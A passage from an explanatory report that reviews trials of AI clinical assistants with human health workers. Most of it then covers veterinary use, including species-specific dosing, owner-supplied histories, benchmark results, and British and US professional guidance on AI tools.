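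The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient, although its prompt asked for concise advice. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare these with the physicians' plans. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. Health workers followed 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second, so they could hardly tell them apart. These results are evidence against the idea that clinicians will filter out a model's bad advice. They also cast doubt on OpenAI's claim in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) that model performance "is no longer the limiting factor".

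Missing facts explain only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the model the physician's account of the symptoms and examination instead of the health worker's, its advice on tests improved. But the model still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

### Why reviewers who read only the notes may see more benefit

Abaluck and colleagues then asked three academic physicians to review the written notes for 59 of the patients, mostly cases with serious errors or large changes. These reviewers found that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after revision. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

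This matters for the results at Penda, where reviewers also worked from notes. A model can make a plan more consistent with the notes, and reviewers will see an improvement. But if the clinician never asked about a symptom, the model can't correct the plan for it and the reviewers won't notice the omission.

The academic physicians may also have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The reviewers had more training and may have given more weight to the risk of strokes and heart attacks years later. The physicians who met the patients may have doubted that someone who came in about another problem would start taking blood pressure tablets.

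The Kano study doesn't rule out that AI Consult improved care in practice. The health workers in Kano knew that a physician would treat the patient, so they had less reason to weigh the advice carefully. They also didn't receive the coaching that Penda provided.

### What these studies can't separate

AI Consult combines GPT-4o, prompts with Kenyan guidelines and worked examples, the timing of each check, the colours, the compulsory pop-ups, and the coaching and rankings. Clinicians in the comparison group had no access to the tool, so the 16% reduction in diagnostic errors is the effect of all these parts together. No one can tell how much smaller the reduction would have been if Penda had removed the worked examples or made the red pop-ups optional.

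AI Consult's prompts don't include instructions to list competing hypotheses, cite record entries or decline to answer, so the studies don't test those instructions either. The tool does flag missing information, which is its closest match to the dog prompt and fits the large fall in history-taking errors. But fuller notes could also explain that fall, more easily than they could explain the improvement in any other category.

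Other randomised trials from 2026 tested different kinds of tools. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) evaluated software that helps patients prepare for an appointment. Agweyu and colleagues cite two more trials. One tested a chatbot for transfers from primary to specialist care, and the other tested a primary care chatbot designed with local communities.

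A clinic chain could test a single instruction by giving every clinician the same tool and randomly varying one clause of the prompt, such as a requirement that the model cite the record entry behind each warning. Changing one clause would probably have a smaller effect than introducing the tool, so the trial would need even more patients to detect an effect on recovery. A simpler first step would be to use Penda's silent mode to run several prompts on the same visits and compare the alerts. Developers would still have to show clinicians the alerts to find out which ones change what clinicians do.

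## How does veterinary practice differ, and what has been tested there?

Almost all the experiments on whether models flag gaps, decline to answer or change a clinician's mind used human cases. Their results apply only partly to veterinary practice, because a vet's patients, records and choices differ from a doctor's in ways that affect what an assistant needs to flag.

### Species, ranges and doses

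A vet in mixed practice may see a cat, a rabbit, a greyhound and a dairy cow in one day, and the effects of a drug or the meaning of a test result can differ between them. One paracetamol tablet can kill a cat. Amoxicillin by mouth is routine for a dog but can fatally disturb a rabbit's gut. Prednisolone could explain the thirsty dog's raised alkaline phosphatase, but it would not explain the same result in a cat, because cats do not make the form of the enzyme that steroids induce. Greyhounds have more red cells than most other breeds of dog, so a greyhound can be anaemic with a count inside the laboratory's normal range.

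The British Veterinary Association warns that AI tools may perform worse for species and breeds that are scarce in their training data. Heinlein (2026), in *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in veterinary medicine decision-making*, asks whether a system trained mostly on cats and dogs could give reliable results for exotic pets or livestock. A vet could easily miss this failure, because a model that hasn't learned the dose for a rabbit can give a dog's dose instead, just as fluently.

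An assistant should therefore name the species that each range and dose comes from, and flag any borrowed from another species, for example "dose from a source on dogs; none found for rabbits". For well-known toxicities, an ordinary software rule is safer than a prompt because it can block every plan that gives paracetamol to a cat. For farm animals, the assistant should also flag a missing withdrawal period, which is the time after treatment during which the animal's meat or milk must not enter the food supply.

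### Histories from owners

Heinlein suggests that AI may put animals at greater risk than human patients because animals can't speak. A human patient can interrupt to say that the pain is on the other side.

The owner supplies the history, which usually mixes what she saw with what she thinks it meant. She may see her tomcat straining in the litter tray and report that he is constipated, when his urethra is blocked and he could die within days. A model given "constipation" as a finding will look for causes of constipation. The assistant should separate what the owner saw, what she concluded and what the vet measured. For this cat, it should also flag that nobody has recorded whether he has passed urine.

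In *Can ChatGPT Diagnose my Collapsing Dog?*, Abani, De Decker and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the histories of 20 dogs that had episodes of collapse or seizures, five with each of four disorders. It identified all five dogs with epilepsy from a visible brain abnormality and four of the five that had fainted, but only two of the five with epilepsy of no known cause and none of the five with a movement disorder that can look like a seizure. Five dogs per disorder are too few for firm conclusions, but the pattern is plausible because these episodes can look much alike to an owner. A useful assistant would point out that there is no video and suggest that the owner film the next episode.

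The owner's interpretation may also come from a chatbot. The BVA notes that clients already use language models to question vets' diagnoses. If an owner says "Cushing's" because ChatGPT suggested it, an assistant built on a similar model may simply agree.

### Tests the owner declined

A test may be missing from a veterinary record because the vet recommended it and the owner could not afford it. An assistant that only lists the test as a data gap tells the vet nothing new. It should distinguish "declined", "not offered" and "not recorded", and say what the vet can still conclude without the result.

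The remaining gaps need ranking by what the owner would get for her money. One rough measure is:

cost per changed decision = price of the test ÷ chance that its result changes the decision

Suppose a thyroid test costs £50 and has a 40% chance of changing the treatment of the hungry, thin cat, while an abdominal scan costs £300 and has a 30% chance. The thyroid test then costs £125 per change in treatment and the scan £1,000. This measure doesn't account for how much each change would help the cat, and a model's estimate of the chances may be poor, so the vet should be able to see and alter the numbers.

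An assistant should use price to order the treatment options it lists, but should not leave any out because of price. The British Veterinary Association (BVA) warns against tools that assign "worthiness" to treatment. An assistant that omitted an expensive operation on the assumption that the owner couldn't pay would be making that judgement for the owner.

### Free-text records, split between practices

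Veterinary records often hold diagnoses as free text instead of standard codes, and converting them is difficult enough to be a research subject. *Fine-tuning foundational models to code diagnoses from veterinary health records* (2024) discusses adapting models built on human medical text, partly because few veterinary language models exist.

Newer general models can extract some facts well. *Classification performance and reproducibility of GPT-4 omni for information extraction* compared GPT-4o with five human readers in identifying six signs of chronic bowel disease in 250 cat records from a referral hospital. GPT-4o found 96.9% of the signs that most of the readers had found, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo found 81.7%. Most readers had not found about one in five of the signs GPT-4o reported. However, 35 of GPT-4o's 43 errors concerned entries on which the readers also disagreed. For such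 entries, an assistant should quote the original words instead of reporting a definite finding.

Even a perfect reading of one practice's record can miss half of the animal's history, because the owner may have moved house, used an out-of-hours clinic or seen a specialist. The Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons (RCVS), which regulates British vets, approved new guidance on records in April 2026. According to its *Standards and Advice* (2026), the RCVS will also update its guidance on taking over cases and requesting histories.

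The assistant should state which dates and practices its record covers. "No steroids recorded" is misleading if the record only goes back to last month. "No steroids recorded since 3 September; earlier history not received" shows the vet that she needs to request the rest.

### A smaller literature

Most animal diseases have been studied much less than common human ones. A vet may have to choose between a trial in a dozen cats, a study in dogs and strong evidence from people. Retrieval software can return all three, and citations make them look equally reliable. The assistant should show the species, the number of animals and the type of study beside each claim. If it finds nothing on the patient's species, it should indicate that before offering evidence from another.

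The shortage also affects tests of the models. *PETQA* (Kim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier veterinary question sets used only multiple choice. For example, *Performance of large language models on veterinary undergraduate multiple-choice examinations* (Alonso Sousa, Bukhari and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 250 questions from a final examination. Such questions list the possible answers, but a vet examining a sick animal has no such list. VetScore, which uses open questions about the veterinary literature, is a partial exception.

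### When euthanasia is an option

A vet can lawfully euthanize a patient to prevent suffering, and an owner may choose this on the day of diagnosis. If the diagnosis was wrong, the mistake cannot be undone. Before the owner decides, the assistant should flag any treatable condition that the findings do not exclude and any quick test that could reveal it. If the animal is in severe pain, waiting for a test prolongs that pain, so the vet still has to judge whether the test is worth the delay.

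An assistant that cites a veterinary survival figure should say which animals it includes, because euthanasia distorts these figures. Suppose a hospital diagnoses a cancer in 100 dogs. Sixty owners choose euthanasia at once, and 30 of the 40 treated dogs live for another year. One-year survival is 30% for all the dogs but 75% for those treated. The 75% figure may be too optimistic, because owners probably chose treatment more often for dogs that were less ill.

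The British Veterinary Association says AI should not make life-or-death decisions or handle sensitive matters such as end-of-life care. An assistant can still set out the prognosis and the evidence for it, but a system prompt should forbid it from recommending for or against euthanasia.

### Tests with written cases, records and photographs

The models' best result comes from written cases. *Performance of large language models versus clinicians and novices in veterinary theriogenology* (Okur, Cengiz and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, two expert clinicians and two novice vets on 15 scenarios about animal reproduction. An expert panel rated the answers on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT-5 Thinking got the highest ratings, followed by ChatGPT-5 and the experts, with the novices last.

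The paper in the *Journal of the American Veterinary Medical Association* nevertheless concludes that the models "approached" the experts. The more modest wording is sensible because two experts are too few to represent the profession. The panel also found the models' answers more consistent and complete, but this finding is subject to the usual limits of written cases.

Results were weaker on cases from real patients. *Assessing the performance of large language models* (Okur, Akçora and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 225 dogs and cats from a Turkish university hospital. The models had to assign each animal an anaesthetic risk class, from 1 (healthy) to 5 (close to death), and write an anaesthetic plan.

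| Model | Correct risk class |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 53.3% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% |

Assigning the classes takes judgement, so a second anaesthetist would not match every one either. But the models often put healthy animals, the easiest cases to check, in too high a class. That error is safer than missing a serious illness, although it could lead to unnecessary tests or persuade an owner to cancel a routine operation. Two veterinary anaesthetists rated ChatGPT-5's plans the most adequate of the three. They rated every plan, whether or not the class was right, so their ratings measure a different ability from the classification results.

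With photographs, the models did worse than novices. Kocaman, Yanmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models for clinical sign-based oral assessment in dogs*, showed 60 pictures of dogs' mouths to novice vets and four models. They compared the answers for nine signs, such as tartar, with the consensus of an expert panel. Accuracy ranged from 33.3% to 95%, but such figures can mislead. If only three of the 60 dogs had a broken tooth, someone who always answered "no" would be right 95% of the time. The researchers therefore also used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

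kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the person who always answers "no", both agreements are 0.95 and kappa is zero.

The novices agreed with the experts significantly better than chance on six of the nine signs, more signs than any model did. For tartar, their kappa was 0.58, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for the two versions of ChatGPT-5.1. Gemini Pro 3 did better than the novices on injuries to the mouth, the only sign on which any model did. Neither the novices nor any model did better than chance on broken teeth, so the most useful response to those pictures might have been to say that a photograph was not enough.

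When the researchers repeated the task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fully matching answers 90% of the time, ChatGPT-5.1 50% and ChatGPT-5.1 Thinking 30%, but the two ChatGPT versions agreed more closely with the experts. A vet who asked twice and trusted the most consistent model would therefore have chosen one that agreed less with the experts.

### Record summaries and owners' questions

*Context Matters* (Poore, Pinard and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial tools that summarise veterinary records. A language model scored the tools' summaries of cancer records for accuracy, completeness, order of events, clinical relevance and organisation. The median scores were 4.61 for Hachiko and 2.55 and 2.45 for its two unnamed competitors.

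The paper's abstract identifies only the winner and includes no statement on whether any of the six authors has a financial tie to it. Someone with no interest in any of the products should repeat the comparison before a practice relies on it. The scores barely changed when the researchers ran the grading three times, which shows that the grader was consistent but not that it was fair. A summary can also be complete without flagging gaps. For example, it can include every entry in a record but not mention that the record contains no urine test.

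PetQA tests how well models answer pet owners' questions, not how well they assist vets, but the questions contain the kind of history that vets receive. Kim and colleagues collected 18,827 questions about dogs and cats from a Korean website, with answers from vets. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 4,000 of the questions.

GPT-4.1 had the best factuality score on text questions, 0.569 out of 1. The score measures how well the facts in the model's answer match those in the vet's, so a correct statement that the vet left out could lower it. An expert also judged 15 of 100 sampled vet answers incorrect. When GPT-4o rated how helpful the models' answers were, without access to the vets' answers, GPT-4.1 got 4.88 out of 5. An answer can therefore be rated almost perfect in this way and still differ considerably from what a vet wrote.

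Retrieving passages from a veterinary reference improved factuality for 12 of the 18 models on text questions, but in one case irrelevant retrieved text led a model to ignore the photograph and give the wrong diagnosis. Further training on the vets' answers lowered factuality for 11 of 14 models. A sample of one model's answers had become shorter, more generic and more cautious, so it seems to have learned the vets' style more than their knowledge.

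PetQA is poorly suited to testing abstention because Kim and colleagues removed uninformative answers, including those that only told the owner to visit a clinic. This made the reference answers more useful, but it also removed cases in which declining to diagnose from a written message may have been right.

### No measurements of vets' decisions

None of these five studies reports whether a model flags data gaps, abstains when it should or cites the right entry in an animal's record. The nearest result comes from a company's test of its own product for animal owners. Improve International's *Vet-AI's automated triage tool outperforms leading AI models in clinical testing* reports that vets reviewed 48 simulated conversations in April 2025. The vets judged that Vet-AI's tool had stopped asking questions at the right point in 81% of cases, compared with 75% for Gemini 2.0, a difference of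 at most three conversations.

None of the five measured whether a vet changed a diagnosis, ordered a different test or overruled a mistake after reading a model's answer, and no published study seems to have done so. Heinlein's review, from February 2026, calls for research on how AI influences vets in ambiguous cases and when its recommendation is wrong. Until that research is done, the estimates of automation bias in doctors are the best available guide, though nobody knows whether vets are more or less easily misled than doctors.

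A first experiment would need few resources. Researchers could give vets a record that lacks one decisive fact, show half of them a model's answer that flags the gap, and count how many in each group ask the owner for the missing fact.

### Professional advice in Britain

British vets have advice on using AI, but the British Veterinary Association says that Britain has little regulation of AI and none specific to the veterinary sector. The association wants the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons and the Veterinary Medicines Directorate, which regulates animal medicines, to take responsibility for regulating AI tools.

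In April 2026, the RCVS agreed advice that applies its existing professional code to AI rather than adding new rules. The RCVS's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in practice* says that vets may use AI to help with decisions but must not delegate them wholly to it. It also says they should question an output's source, assumptions and limitations, as they would a research paper's. This is harder with a chatbot's answer than with a paper, because the answer has no methods section and can change each time the question is asked.

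One instruction is to enter only relevant possible diagnoses in the clinical record, not a generated list that includes irrelevant ones. This should help prevent a later reader, or another model, from treating a machine's suggestion as a vet's suspicion. But a vet who deletes the whole list may also delete her reason for ruling out a condition, so an assistant should let her keep individual hypotheses with her own comments.

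BVA (2026) published its position on AI on 7 January. The position sets out eight principles, including human oversight and explainability, and ranks uses of AI by how much they influence clinical decisions. The BVA expects more from companies than the RCVS does, and says they must provide confidence scores, suitable explanations and external validation.

A third document, the Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance's draft *AI Provider Information Framework for Veterinary Practice* (2026), lists 23 kinds of information that companies should disclose. The RCVS and the company Digital Practice lead the Alliance, according to the RCVS's *Transparency Alliance consults the veterinary professions on responsible AI framework*. A survey on the draft closed on 6 July, and BVA (2026) replied that the level of detail was about right.

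| Subject | RCVS advice | BVA position | Alliance's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Vets and veterinary nurses | Vets, developers and regulators | Developers and the practices that buy from them |
| Final decision | Stays with the professional | Stays with the professional | A vet should oversee output that leads towards a diagnosis |
| Uncertainty | Users should question limits and assumptions | Companies must give confidence scores | Companies should describe how the tool shows uncertainty and flags low-confidence cases |
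| Species | No specific advice | Warns of bias against under-represented species and breeds | Companies should name the species, breeds and ages tested, and known gaps in the training data |
| AI-written records | Check by hand | Never approve output without review | Scrutiny should rise with influence on the record |

The draft sorts tools into three risk bands, and a language-model diagnostic assistant could fit two of them. Decision support is "moderate" when a vet clearly makes the decision, but any tool that influences diagnosis is "high". The company proposes the band and the practice checks it. The band affects only one item in the draft, the account of the tool's independent evidence, which must be full for a high-risk tool but can be lighter for a moderate one. For veterinary language models, companies have least to show on this item.

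Under the draft, diagnostic tools should also come with figures for sensitivity and specificity, the shares of sick and healthy animals, respectively, that a test classifies correctly. These figures suit software that checks an X-ray for one disease. A free-text list of hypotheses has no single sensitivity, so a developer would have to measure accuracy separately for each important disease and decide whether a disease listed third counts as detected.

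### The position in the United States

Veterinary AI software does not need federal approval before sale in the United States. Brundage (2026), in *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure*, explains that regulation applies instead to the vet who uses the tool, through the ordinary standards of professional practice. Human diagnostic software is exempt from approval if a professional can review its advice. This exemption gives veterinary developers no incentive to make their software's advice reviewable, because they already need no approval.

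The licensing boards therefore direct their guidance at vets. The American Association of Veterinary State Boards holds that vets must understand the risks and limitations of AI, be fully open about using it, protect clients' data and obtain informed consent when appropriate (Venit, 2025). Some practices want more specific direction. Nolen, in *Building a framework for responsible AI in veterinary medicine*, quotes a consultant who told a professional forum in October 2025 that clinics were looking to bodies like the American Veterinary Medical Association to define appropriate use.

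Vets may struggle to find out a tool's limitations. In November 2025, Brundage checked the public documents of 71 clinical AI products against a list of 25 items, such as training data, validation and known failures. Forty-five products disclosed none of the items. Only one of the 47 products in the group that includes language models offered validation evidence, compared with about 37% of the image-reading products. Only one of the 71 disclosed the species, breed, age or sex of the animals in its training data, or results for such groups.

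A claim of "92% sensitivity" earned no credit unless it came with details such as a sample size or a citation. One person did all the scoring. Brundage counted only publicly available documents, so some vendors may share more with a practice that asks before it buys.
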